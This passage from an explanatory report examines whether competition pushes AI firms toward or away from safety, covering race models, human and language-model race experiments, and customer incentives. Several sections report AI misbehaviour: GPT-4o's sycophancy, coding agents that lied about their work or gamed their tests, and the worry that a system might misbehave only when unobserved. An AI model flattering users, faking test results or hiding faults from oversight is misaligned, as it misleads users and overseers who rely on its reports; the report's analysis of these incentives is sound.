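They also find that publishing capabilities can either raise or lower the risk. With enmity at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, public knowledge of capabilities is more dangerous than private knowledge, where each state knows only its own, when m is above 6, and safer when m is below 6. As m falls and leads become less decisive, evenly matched rivals who know each other's capabilities quickly lose their reason to cut corners, and each becomes more careful when the other does. A weak state that knows only its own capability expects to be well behind, so a little more luck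 in the race barely changes its calculation and it keeps taking risks. If no state knew even its own capability, the risk would be no higher than under private knowledge at any m, though it is hard to see how anyone would bring this about.

In an extension, the loser's system can cause a disaster as well. Each side then invests less in safety, because part of the benefit of its caution goes to its rival.

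The paper supports the model with a historical example. In 1957, Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, presumably hoping that the United States would give up the race. The US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, and the Americans rushed to catch up. By 1961, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. If the true numbers had been public, the rush might not have happened. This is a good example of a country speeding up because it wrongly thought it was behind, but it provides little evidence about whether the Americans built their missiles less safely as a result.

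The paper's example of decisiveness is the atomic bomb. Around 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing key results on fission. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the United States began spending heavily on the project. It later went ahead with the first test despite Edward Teller's earlier fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The timing fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that the country had entered a world war.

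AI firms reveal much of their capability when they release models, so they are closer to the case where rivals' capabilities are public than most weapons programmes are. Rapid changes at the top of the Artificial Analysis index suggest that a small lead currently does little to settle the market. If so, publishing capabilities probably makes firms more careful on balance. That would change if one release were going to settle the market for years and firms could foresee it.

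### More firms, and racing at a loss

A firm's own loss in a disaster may be too small to restrain it once it has many rivals. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental work. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed raises its chance of building AGI first, while safety lowers the chance of "doom" but slows the firm down.

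In an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026) made completion times random and let the chance of catastrophe depend on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. If a catastrophe occurs, every firm suffers a large loss. Otherwise, only the winner gets the prize.

A small illustration with these ingredients reproduces the main results. Its functions and numbers are invented, and simpler than a realistic model would need. Each of n firms has resources b and spends a share q on speed and the rest on safety. It completes AGI at a random time, at a rate of b × q per year. If it finishes first, the chance of disaster is q, so a firm that spends 30% of its resources on speed causes a disaster 30% of the time when it wins. A successful winner earns V, a disaster costs every firm L, and firms discount the future at a yearly rate r. Firm i's expected payoff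 is

[b·qᵢ(1 − qᵢ)·V − L·Σ b·qⱼ²] ÷ [r + Σ b·qⱼ]

where the sums run over all the firms, including firm i. The top line is the prize the firm expects per year minus the disaster losses it expects per year, whoever causes them. The bottom line converts this into a present value.

When every firm chooses the same q and none can gain by changing it,

[V − 2q(V + L)] × (r + nbq) = bq × [(1 − q)V − nqL]

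The last bracket has the same sign as (1 − q)V/n − qL, which is what the arrival of AGI is worth to a firm before anyone knows who will win. Both are zero when n = 2 + V/L. The table uses V = 2, L = 1, a discount rate of 10% and a fixed pool of resources that the firms share equally. If the firms spent the whole pool on speed, AGI would arrive in a year on average.

| Firms | Disaster risk | Value of AGI's arrival to each firm | Risk if the firms chose jointly | Disaster risk with twice the resources |
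|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.7% | 1.47 | 17.7% | 13.9% |
| 2 | 27.9% | 0.44 | 14.5% | 26.8% |
| 4 | 33.3% | 0.00 | 10.8% | 33.3% |
| 8 | 35.9% | −0.20 | 7.3% | 36.3% |

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing the same resources among more firms raises the share that goes to speed. Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita point out that with many rivals each firm has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, which weakens its incentive to race. But a firm suffers the consequences of its own recklessness only if it wins, and with more rivals it wins less often, so it has less reason to be careful. On balance, the industry speeds up and a catastrophe becomes more likely when AGI arrives.

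Society would apply the same discount for the chance of losing, as in the benchmark model, so the gap between the second and fourth columns has other causes. A firm counts its own loss in a disaster but not its rivals', and it counts the prize as a gain even when it has only taken the prize from someone else. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) similarly divides the incentive to race into discounting, harm to others and the contest for the prize.

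Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, which is four firms in the illustration. Firms can expect to gain from achieving AGI in markets below that size, but in larger markets they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value. With eight firms, each expects to lose 0.20 when AGI arrives, because it has only a one-in-eight chance of taking the prize but faces the same risk of disaster as everyone else. Winning would still be worth 0.92 to it.

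Leaving the race doesn't protect a firm in this position from a disaster that a rival causes. If one of the eight firms dropped out and the others carried on as before, its discounted payoff would fall from −0.16 to −0.27. As Dziuda explained to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Bueno de Mesquita adds that firms in a race like this could sincerely want regulation that binds all of them. A chief executive who warns about AI while spending billions on it therefore isn't necessarily inconsistent.

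The critical size of a market depends on how much a firm would lose in a disaster compared with how much it could win. In the illustration, the critical size is 12 firms when the prize is worth ten times the loss. If the loss is far larger than the prize, the critical size is barely above two. A disaster that killed everyone would presumably be a very large loss, so even a handful of leading developers could exceed the critical size for that kind of risk.

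### Why extra resources can help or hurt

Restricting computing power may not make a race safer. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner, but whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the critical market size. As the last column of the table shows, doubling every firm's resources lowers the disaster risk with one or two firms, leaves it unchanged with four and raises it slightly with eight.

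In the illustration, impatience causes this. Two firms both want AGI soon, which is one reason they favour speed. With more resources it will come soon anyway, so they can be more careful. Eight firms would prefer it to come later, which restrains them a little, but this restraint weakens as the industry's resources grow, because any delay is then worth less.

The effect is small except for a single firm. Dziuda concludes that policymakers should limit the number of competitors, then give those that remain enough resources to pursue safety as well as capability. Extra resources without the limit would bring AGI sooner and, above the cutoff, make it more dangerous.

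In the benchmark, a firm invests less in alignment when its rival invests more. But in this race, according to the Harris School of Public Policy, a firm that credibly commits to moving slowly should lead its competitors to slow down too. In the illustration, if one of two firms commits to spending 26% on speed instead of 27.9%, the other cuts its share to 27.5%. The first firm's payoff rises by about 1% and its rival's by about 7%, so a firm has some reason to commit first but gains much more if its rival does. The commitment has to be modest, because if the first firm goes down to 20%, it ends up worse off than if it had made no commitment.

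The researchers think a public AI project that puts safety before speed could play a similar role, because private firms would slow down in response to a slow competitor.

The effect of extra firms depends heavily on what makes the race dangerous. In a related model from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), adding players makes the race less reckless. The firms in the illustration also commit to one speed for the whole race, whereas those in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) can pause.

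### People in an artificial race

All these models assume that firms reach an equilibrium. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people actually play. They recruited participants online and paired them, with each participant playing a company that develops a technology.

In each round, both players simultaneously chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more points immediately, with 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. A race lasted at least five rounds. It had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one, so its expected length was nine rounds. The player who was further ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

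Unsafe choices raised the risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback. The risk was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

The fixed prize makes even one Unsafe choice very tempting. If both players choose Safe for nine rounds, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other keeps choosing Safe, the Unsafe player wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 points. With a maximum risk of 90%, that one choice gives the player a 10% chance of losing those points, so the expected score is about 99. With a maximum risk of 60%, it is about 103. The higher risk makes a much bigger difference if both players choose Unsafe in every round. They then tie, and each player's expected score is about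 27 points at 60% and 7 at 90%.

Before collecting the data, the researchers predicted that people would play Safe more often at 90% than at 60%, but they found no difference. A separate test of participants' appetite for risk did not predict their choices either. An evolutionary version of the theory, in which successful strategies spread through a population, had predicted that Unsafe play would fall from 98% to 2% between the two levels at the researchers' main settings. The theory fit the human data better only when they assumed that players' choices were much noisier.

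They later added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe more often than members of either other group, by about a third of a standard deviation. (One figure caption gives the opposite direction, but the regression results and the researchers' discussion both support this one.) So people did respond to risk, but only when the difference was large.

The other findings come from unplanned analyses of 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest is that a player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, in a regression that also accounted for the player's own last choice and position. Players who chose Unsafe in the first round also tended to choose it more often later. One firm's shortcut could therefore spread through an industry even if nobody in it particularly likes taking risks.

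The evidence for the finding in the paper's title, that falling behind drives unsafe play, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the player who was ahead was less likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048) and lost significance when the researchers excluded opening moves. After a player's own Unsafe choice, the estimated effect of being ahead was in the opposite direction. In the simplest regression that included position, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe.

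The rules also give a trailing player a reason to take risks. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so choosing Unsafe earns more. A real firm that falls behind can still face lawsuits and lose customers if it releases a badly aligned system. In theory, too, whether a trailing competitor takes risks depends on its circumstances. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe model states that can wait until they understand a technology better. They find that a weak or only moderately hostile trailing state doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but they expect a capable and very hostile one to cut corners.

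The experiment also can't show that competition makes people less safe, because every participant had a rival and every race had the same prize. A comparison group playing alone, or for a prize that grew with the winner's lead, would have tested this directly. A setback also hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas in the race models it hurts everyone.

### Language models in the same race

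In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) ran the same two-player game with seven language models and compared them with the human participants. The table gives the share of Unsafe choices in the first five rounds, averaged over the three risk levels.

| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
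| Humans | 56% |
| Gemini models (three) | 73% to 83% |

GPT-5.4-nano played Unsafe at almost the same average rate as humans. But humans responded mainly to what their rival had just done, while no single factor explained GPT-5.4-nano's choices well. Claude Sonnet 5 was more like the humans in this respect, although it played Unsafe far less often. People also varied much more than runs of the same model did. Some people were cautious throughout and others aggressive, while 95% of GPT-5-nano's runs fell into three mostly safe patterns.

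The models played against copies of themselves, which probably exaggerates the differences between them. A cautious model has little reason to change when its rival is also cautious, while aggressive copies give each other strong reason to continue. The averages don't show how Claude Opus 5, which nearly always began with both sides choosing Safe, would behave against one of the Gemini models.

It is also unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which was not one of the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly in only 22% of questions and calculated expected payoffs correctly in 17%. In another test, they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. Changing the story around the game changed how the model played when P meant safe but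 not when Q did, although the game was the same. Larger models may well do better, but a low rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence that a model has weighed the risk against the prize.

The study also included races with three to five players, where theories differ on the effect of extra competitors. Unsafe play did not rise or fall steadily with the number of players. Falling behind had no consistent effect either. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe in 20% of rounds when it was leading and 33% when it was last. When its instructions described a risk-seeking executive, it chose Unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position.

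## Do customers reward the better-aligned system?

Race models leave out customers, and the benchmark model assumes that customers know exactly what each system is worth. In practice, customers notice some faults, miss others and enjoy a few, so what a firm earns from alignment depends on the kind of fault it removes.

### Travel agencies that rent a chatbot

Suppose several travel agencies use a rented chatbot for customer service. It saves staff time, but now and then it gives a customer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency's reputation suffers. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a market like this one, in which a single provider supplies the language model and several firms compete with each other while using it. The model has four stages:

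1. The provider decides how much safety data to collect and trains the model on it.
2. The provider bargains with each firm separately over a fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety data of its own to add.
4. The firms choose how much to produce, and prices settle at the level where customers buy it all.

Serving one customer costs a firm

a + b/n^β

where n is the effective amount of safety data behind its chatbot. (These letters have nothing to do with the a and b of earlier models.) The first term, a, is the cost with a perfectly trained system, including any accidents that training can't prevent. The second is the cost of avoidable accidents, which starts at b and shrinks as the data grows, at a speed set by β. The formula borrows its shape from neural scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's errors fall as a power of the amount of training data. If a is $4, b is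 $1 and β is 1/2, a booking costs $5 at the baseline, $4.50 with four times the data and $4.10 with a hundred times. Extra safety data never makes the chatbot less useful, because Tsoy counts any alignment tax as part of a.

A firm's own data fits its work better than the provider's does. If the firm collects k examples and the provider collects N, the firm's effective amount of data is k + N^ρ, with ρ between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1/2, 10,000 examples from the provider do as much for a firm as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every firm.

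Each firm collects data until one more example costs as much as it saves, which gives a target of

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the cost of an example, and A is the profit a firm loses for each dollar increase in its cost per customer. The firm counts the examples the provider has already supplied and collects only the additional ones it wants. So, up to the point where firms stop collecting, extra data from the provider changes who pays for safety but not the total amount of data.

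In Tsoy's model, a firm's target doesn't depend on how much its rivals invest, unlike in the benchmark. The firms sell somewhat different products, and the chatbot makes only a small difference to their costs, so a firm with a worse system keeps most of its customers and still has a reason to improve it. Tsoy doesn't expect this to hold in industries where AI can drive a competitor out of business.

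### Too much from the firms, too little from the provider

An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can sell more trips. Some of those sales are taken from other agencies, so they add to the agency's profit but not to the industry's. Agencies therefore collect more safety data than would maximise the industry's total profit.

How much more depends on how similar their products are. Tsoy measures similarity by substitutability, γ, which is close to 0 for products that hardly compete and close to 1 for nearly identical ones. The table applies the formulas to five firms with β = 1, a case in which the provider supplies less than the firms want. Values are scaled so that the firms' choice at γ = 0.1 equals 100.

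| Substitutability | Data behind each firm's system | Best for industry profit | Best for market welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 91 | 119 |
| 0.5 | 83 | 55 | 86 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 39 | 71 |

As products become more alike, firms collect less, but the amount rises relative to the industry's optimum, from 10% above it to about twice it. They collect less because close competition reduces profits, and a firm that earns little on each sale has less to gain from making sales cheaper. The amount rises again only when products are nearly identical and competition for customers outweighs this effect. With five firms, that rise is tiny.

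Market welfare is the industry's profit plus the benefit consumers get from its products. By that standard, the firms in the first two rows invest too little. With m firms, they invest too much only if γ²(m − 1) + γ is greater than 2. Two firms can never meet this condition, so they always invest too little. Market welfare leaves out the harm that accidents do directly to consumers. Counting that harm usually strengthens the case for more safety data, but Tsoy notes an exception when training can't prevent most of the harm, because a safer product sells more and the added sales lead to more harm.

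The provider has a different problem, because it pays for its data before it bargains over fees, and each firm then pays it only part of what the data is worth to that firm. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, ρ is 1/2 and firms pay by subscription, the provider collects about a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit, as long as the firms are still collecting data of their own. The firms would all gain by paying it to collect more, but they don't because each negotiates alone.

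The provider does worse if firms pay per token (a short piece of text, the usual unit for billing AI use) instead of by subscription. A per-token fee raises the cost of every sale, so the firm loses customers to its rivals and resists a high fee. Firms resist more when their products are closer substitutes. With five firms and substitutability of γ = 0.9, the provider's investment drops to about 11% of the industry's optimum. Under subscriptions, substitutability doesn't affect the provider as long as firms still collect data themselves.

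Underinvestment isn't certain, because a provider shared by many firms may invest more than is best for the industry. Its data can be so valuable that the firms stop collecting their own, and each firm then pays partly for the chance to take customers from the others. Adding firms therefore lowers each firm's target but raises the provider's return, and total safety falls at first and later rises.

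Tsoy expects competition among several providers to lower fees but leave investment unchanged, as long as switching providers is costly. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety never reduces investment, although a strict one may make AI unprofitable. In an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, a weak minimum can reduce investment.

These results depend on b. Tsoy assumes that accidents harm the firm that deploys the system, through lost reputation or penalties. If customers never noticed the bad legal advice and no regulator punished it, b would be zero and no firm would collect any safety data, no matter how strong the competition. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and covers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more data. The finding that firms overinvest relative to industry profit is therefore no reason to worry less about a developer losing control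 of its system.

### Choosing among systems with different faults

Competition might also help users when every available system is misaligned, provided the systems are misaligned in different ways. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems, each of which favours its sponsor's drugs.

In a hypothetical example, half of the doctor's patients need drug A and half need drug B. The right drug is worth 10 to the doctor and the wrong one 6. Provider A values what the doctor values, plus 6 when the doctor prescribes drug A and minus 6 when the doctor prescribes drug B. Provider B has the opposite bias. If provider A had no competitor, its system would recommend drug A for every patient, and the doctor would get 8 on average instead of 10.

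Now suppose the doctor can try both systems and keep the better one. If provider A's system still recommends drug A to everyone, provider B gets 8 − 6 = 2. B would get 10 by offering an honest system, because the doctor would choose it and it prescribes each drug equally often, so the bias cancels out. There is therefore no equilibrium with a biased system, and the doctor gets honest advice even though the provider would prefer not to give it.

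The two biases cancel because the average of the providers' preferences is exactly the doctor's. Collina and colleagues require a similar condition, that some weighted average of the providers' preferences comes within ε of the user's, apart from a constant. The weights can't be negative, must add up to 1, and must be the same for every action in every situation. The set of all such weighted averages is called the convex hull. With three providers, it is a triangle with one provider's preferences at each corner, and the user's preferences can be anywhere inside it, including far from all three corners.

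If the condition holds and the user picks the single best system after a trial, then in every equilibrium the user gets within 2ε of what a perfectly aligned system would deliver. The proof generalises the example. Suppose the user were doing worse than that. Any provider could then win the user by offering the aligned system. Since none does, every provider must like the present outcome at least as much as the outcome from offering it. The present outcome must then also be at least as good under the weighted average of the providers' preferences. But that average is close to the user's own preferences, which contradicts the assumption that the user is doing worse than the bound.

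Collina and colleagues prove similar results for a user who consults all the systems before each decision. These results require further conditions, for example, that an aligned system could teach the user which action is best.

The theorem assumes that any provider can switch to the aligned system at no cost, so it leaves out the alignment budget that a firm has to set. If switching cost each provider K, measured on the same scale as the user's payoff, the same proof would guarantee the user K less. The theorem therefore applies better to misalignment that a firm chooses, such as promoting a sponsor, than to misalignment that it doesn't know how to remove.

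The user also has to work out which system is best over the whole range of cases, and a week of good experiences isn't enough to show that. The systems' faults also have to differ. If both providers gained whenever the doctor prescribed anything, neither a weighted average nor competition would remove the bias towards prescribing. Flattery may be a shared fault of this kind, since every firm with a chatbot benefits when users come back.

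The experiments mostly test whether the convex-hull condition is realistic. In one, Collina and colleagues prompted a language model to score 1,000 moral scenarios as an "everyday person", and treated its scores as the user's preferences. They then created 100 imperfect copies by rewording the prompt. The best weighted combination of the copies had an error about 52% lower than the best single copy. In a second experiment, the user's preferences were average human ratings of films, and the best combination's error was about 71% lower. A plain average did worse than the best single copy on films, so the weights matter. They also compared nine language models with individual Americans' answers to opinion polls. A combination again came closer to a person than any one model did, though here the weights didn't have to add up to 1.

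These errors are averages, but the condition as stated concerns the largest error in any case (the proof only needs it to hold for the outcomes that matter in equilibrium). The faults in copies of one prompt may also be more or less varied than those in real products, and the experiments don't show which.

Further experiments simulated the competition itself, with up to six providers and a handful of situations and actions. The user always did at least as well as the theorem guarantees, and usually better. In most cases, adding a second provider greatly improved the user's results. This is encouraging for a market with only a few leading developers, if they do differ.

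### The argument that alignment sells itself

Outside formal models, optimists point to products whose sales depend on alignment. Elicit, an AI research assistant, sells to people who stake their reputations on its answers. It breaks research questions into small steps that users can check, which makes the product more accurate and the system easier to oversee. For a company like this, investing in alignment is profitable from the start.

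Some advocates expect alignment to go from a cost (an "alignment tax") to a source of profit, as clean energy did. Solar panels cost $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. In 2015 Georgetown, a traditionally conservative city in Texas, moved to renewable power because it was cheaper in the long run and its price was more stable. Alignment techniques that now make a model slower or more expensive could improve in the same way once enough firms have invested in them.

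The comparison is weaker than it looks. A kilowatt-hour from a solar panel runs a fridge exactly as well as one from a coal plant, and the bill shows which costs less. No bill shows a customer how aligned a system is. Solar power also became cheap after decades of public research and policy support, so its history is at least as good an argument for subsidising alignment research as for leaving it to the market. (Several advocates do want government funding.)

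Rinehart argues that competition has pushed developers towards alignment, and explains this progress with an idea from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Society can't know in advance what will be safe, so it has to search, and each mistake it corrects makes the next one easier to correct. Competing developers do this searching when they build, test and repair their systems, although they can only correct the mistakes that somebody notices.

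Sceptics focus on the mistakes that nobody notices. A system might behave well in everyday use and misbehave only when the stakes are high and it can avoid detection. Until then, customers get the same service as an aligned system would give them, so they have no reason to pay more for the aligned one. Firms would pay to avoid public embarrassments, such as the threats Microsoft's Bing chatbot made to users in 2023, but would have little commercial reason to study deception. They might train away the visible symptoms and convince themselves that the system is safe.

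Optimists argue that customers could still reward alignment. Buyers of AI could rely on a regulator or a public testing institute, as buyers of medicines do, even if only a few hundred people could follow the technical argument. Customers might also become wary before any real accident if developers repeatedly caught their models carrying out harmful plans in the laboratory. Ethical labels tend to shift purchases only slightly, but alignment, unlike the causes behind those labels, benefits the buyer.

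The last answer holds for a coding agent that fakes its tests. It is less convincing for a hidden fault, because buyers can ignore a benefit they never experience about as easily as they ignore an ethical label. Public testing would help more, but only if the tests can find faults that customers can't.

### How users treated GPT-4o

OpenAI's experience with flattery is the best-documented case of customer pressure on a developer, and the pressure went both ways. To choose between new versions of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, the company ran an A/B test in April 2025, giving different versions to different groups of users. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that users preferred one version's answers and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought this version flattered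 people extravagantly and tried too hard to keep them talking.

OpenAI released it anyway and completed the rollout on April 25. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the reasons. The company had no test for flattery before release, its other tests looked good, and it gave users' approval more weight than its own testers' doubts. One training change rewarded the model for answers that users gave a thumbs-up, which probably made the flattery worse.

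Complaints began at once. One user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it "has potential". OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a statement published soon afterwards, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

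So customers did punish a misaligned product, and OpenAI withdrew it within days. But the flattery was crude enough for people to make fun of. The objections came from OpenAI's most vocal customers, and the same product had just passed a test with ordinary users. The company went back to its March version, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, seemed to include that version when he called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. The March version flattered users less and drew no comparable protest. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died.

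In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford and the non-profit Common Sense Media compared the two and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. Some users found it cold and said they had lost a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back after paying subscribers asked for more time and said they preferred its warmth (OpenAI 2026).

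Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. An accompanying memo set a target of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Rivals made an alignment improvement more expensive to keep, much as in the payoff table where the firm that skips the investment gets the revenue.

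OpenAI retired GPT-4o in February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day. More than 21,000 people signed a petition to save it, according to Small (2026). The 0.1% figure doesn't show that users had come to prefer a more candid chatbot, because they had to pick GPT-4o over the default, and OpenAI had meanwhile made its newer models warmer and let users choose a friendly tone. Small also mentions several wrongful-death lawsuits that named GPT-4o. In Tsoy's terms, courts and newspapers were raising b while many customers were not.

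### Do people prefer flattery when they can compare?

Experiments support the idea that customers dislike losing flattery more than they like gaining it. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one language model four personalities. An "objective" one was told to put accuracy before agreement, two were flattering to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. They first tested all four on factual questions while a simulated user pressed for a wrong answer. The objective version was right 82% of the time, the baseline 60% and the most flattering version 9%.

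About 400 people then each talked to one version, either about policy questions such as a four-day week or to get feedback on emails they had written. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, and less trustworthy than the baseline. The flattering versions did no better than the baseline. The final emails were about equally good whichever version had helped.

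A firm that makes a model like this one more candid can therefore expect lower ratings, while a firm that makes it more flattering than usual gains nothing. This may be why the extreme update failed and the milder version survived. However, the participants had little chance to see the accuracy they were giving up, because questions about a four-day week have no agreed answer. A person who had lost money on bad advice might have rated the candid version differently.

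In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging system, then chose one to continue with. The flattering system was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. These people tended to say that it understood them best or was the easiest to talk to, but were no more likely than others to say that it gave the most useful advice. The 45% who chose one of the other two systems are enough customers to sustain a business if a firm can reach them.

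Some users do lose patience with flattery over time. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) examined online discussions of flattery in ChatGPT and found people who no longer believed its praise because it praised everything. But only about 1.3% of the discussions mentioned this loss of trust, and other users said the validation was good for their mental health.

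### Coding agents that cheat, and what buyers pay for

The market should correct cheating on programming tasks more easily than flattery. In 2025 users complained that new models from several developers lied about what they had done or gamed their tests, but many of these users kept using the models. Some of those who complained had switched from more honest models because the new ones were much more capable.

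This evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the benchmark model, where a customer buys the system with the highest total value. An agent that finishes twice as many jobs and cheats on a few can be worth more than an honest one. Its developer would still earn more by removing the cheating, and developers have worked on that. The monitor described in *The Verification Horizon* is one example. Developers have the most reason to remove the cheating that customers catch.

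Many business customers can switch systems easily. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) studied OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers buy access to many models. Apps commonly used several models at once, and new models reached a stable level of use within weeks. Some releases took customers from rivals, while others mostly attracted new ones. An AI company whose model starts to cheat more could therefore lose business quickly, without any customer having to cancel a contract.

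Some of these buyers will pay for quality. *State of AI* (2026), a later study of OpenRouter, found that demand responded only weakly to price overall. Businesses with critical tasks paid for expensive models, hobbyists chose cheap ones, and many nearly free models attracted little use, in some cases because they weren't reliable enough. Reliability here depends on both alignment and competence, so the premium can't be credited to alignment alone.

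Paying more also doesn't necessarily get buyers better quality. Several companies may host the same open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, and their results can still differ in accuracy. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) compared such hosts and found almost no correlation between price and accuracy (0.05), but a clear one between price and delay (−0.61), so more expensive hosts tended to be faster. Customers notice a slow answer immediately, but they need a careful test to find out that a host is less accurate. If prices don't reflect even accuracy, which buyers can measure with some effort, they are unlikely to reflect a fault that appears only when nobody is checking.

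Direct evidence on what consumers would pay for alignment is scarce. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between hypothetical subscriptions. The plans differed in price and in whether staff read the conversations, the company trained on them, or answers contained sponsored content. Sponsored content is the feature closest to alignment, since it resembles the doctor's biased adviser, but no plan offered a system that was more honest or more likely to follow instructions.

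The closest available evidence is a survey in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) of what people would pay an AI agent to do for them. People who trusted AI more had about 50% higher odds of being willing to pay any monthly fee. Among those willing to pay, trust had no clear relation to the amount. If this holds for real purchases, a more trusted system gains more customers rather than a higher price from each. But trust is a poor guide to alignment, because Cheng and colleagues found that people placed more trust in flattering models, even in the models' integrity.

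## What if a system's value is not proportional to its alignment?

The benchmark model assumed that every unit of alignment investment adds the same value, $10 million in the worked example. In real systems, the added value probably varies. A firm's first repairs may be worth the most, or its system may be almost useless until the firm finishes the last repair. The rule P(best) × v′(a) = c′(a) still describes small changes in the budget, but v′(a), the value of a little more alignment, now depends on how aligned the system already is.

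### Starting with the easy repairs

A sensible firm first fixes the faults that are most common and cheapest to repair, so each further repair tends to add less value. Tsoy's cost curve also shows diminishing returns. In the travel example, the first fourfold increase in safety data saves more than the 25-fold increase that follows.

If alignment has diminishing returns, the chance of losing reduces a firm's investment by a smaller percentage. For example, if v(a) is 10√a instead of 10a and the cost is still 5a², a firm certain to have the best system invests 0.63, a firm with a 50% chance invests 0.40, and a firm with a 10% chance invests 0.14. When value was proportional to alignment, the amounts were 1, 0.5 and 0.1. A firm whose chance of winning halves now cuts its investment by 37% instead of 50%, because it first gives up the repairs that add least.

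### Long jobs in which every step has to work

The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded because one of them, the O-rings, failed at the temperature on launch day. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built a model of production around cases like this. Making a product takes n tasks, and a worker's quality, q, is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task on average. Leaving capital aside, a product that would be worth V if everyone worked perfectly has an expected value of

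V × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

Mistakes in different tasks are independent, and quantity can't replace quality, so a restaurant can't make up for a mediocre chef by hiring two.

A coding agent on a long job resembles one of these production lines. Some of its mistakes come from incompetence and others, such as faking a test, come from misalignment, but either kind ruins the job. The table shows how often a 100-step job succeeds and how many percentage points two kinds of improvement would add to that success rate.

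| Reliability per step | Job succeeds | Gain from 0.001 more reliability per step | Gain from halving the errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.6% | 0.07 | 7.4 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 3.9 | 24 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 9.5 | 4.6 |

Suppose a job is worth $1,000 if all 100 of its tasks are done correctly, and the leading firm's agent has a reliability of 0.99 on each task while the laggard's has 0.95. Adding 0.001 to reliability raises the expected value of the leader's work by $39 a job and the laggard's by 66 cents. Kremer points out that the value of improving one task depends on the quality of all the others, so a firm that already does the other 99 well gains most from improving the last. The benchmark's discount for the chance of having the better system increases the relative difference. If the leader's chance is 90%, the same improvement is worth $35 to the leader and about 7 cents to the laggard.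 The leader therefore has far more reason to keep investing, and the gap between the firms widens.

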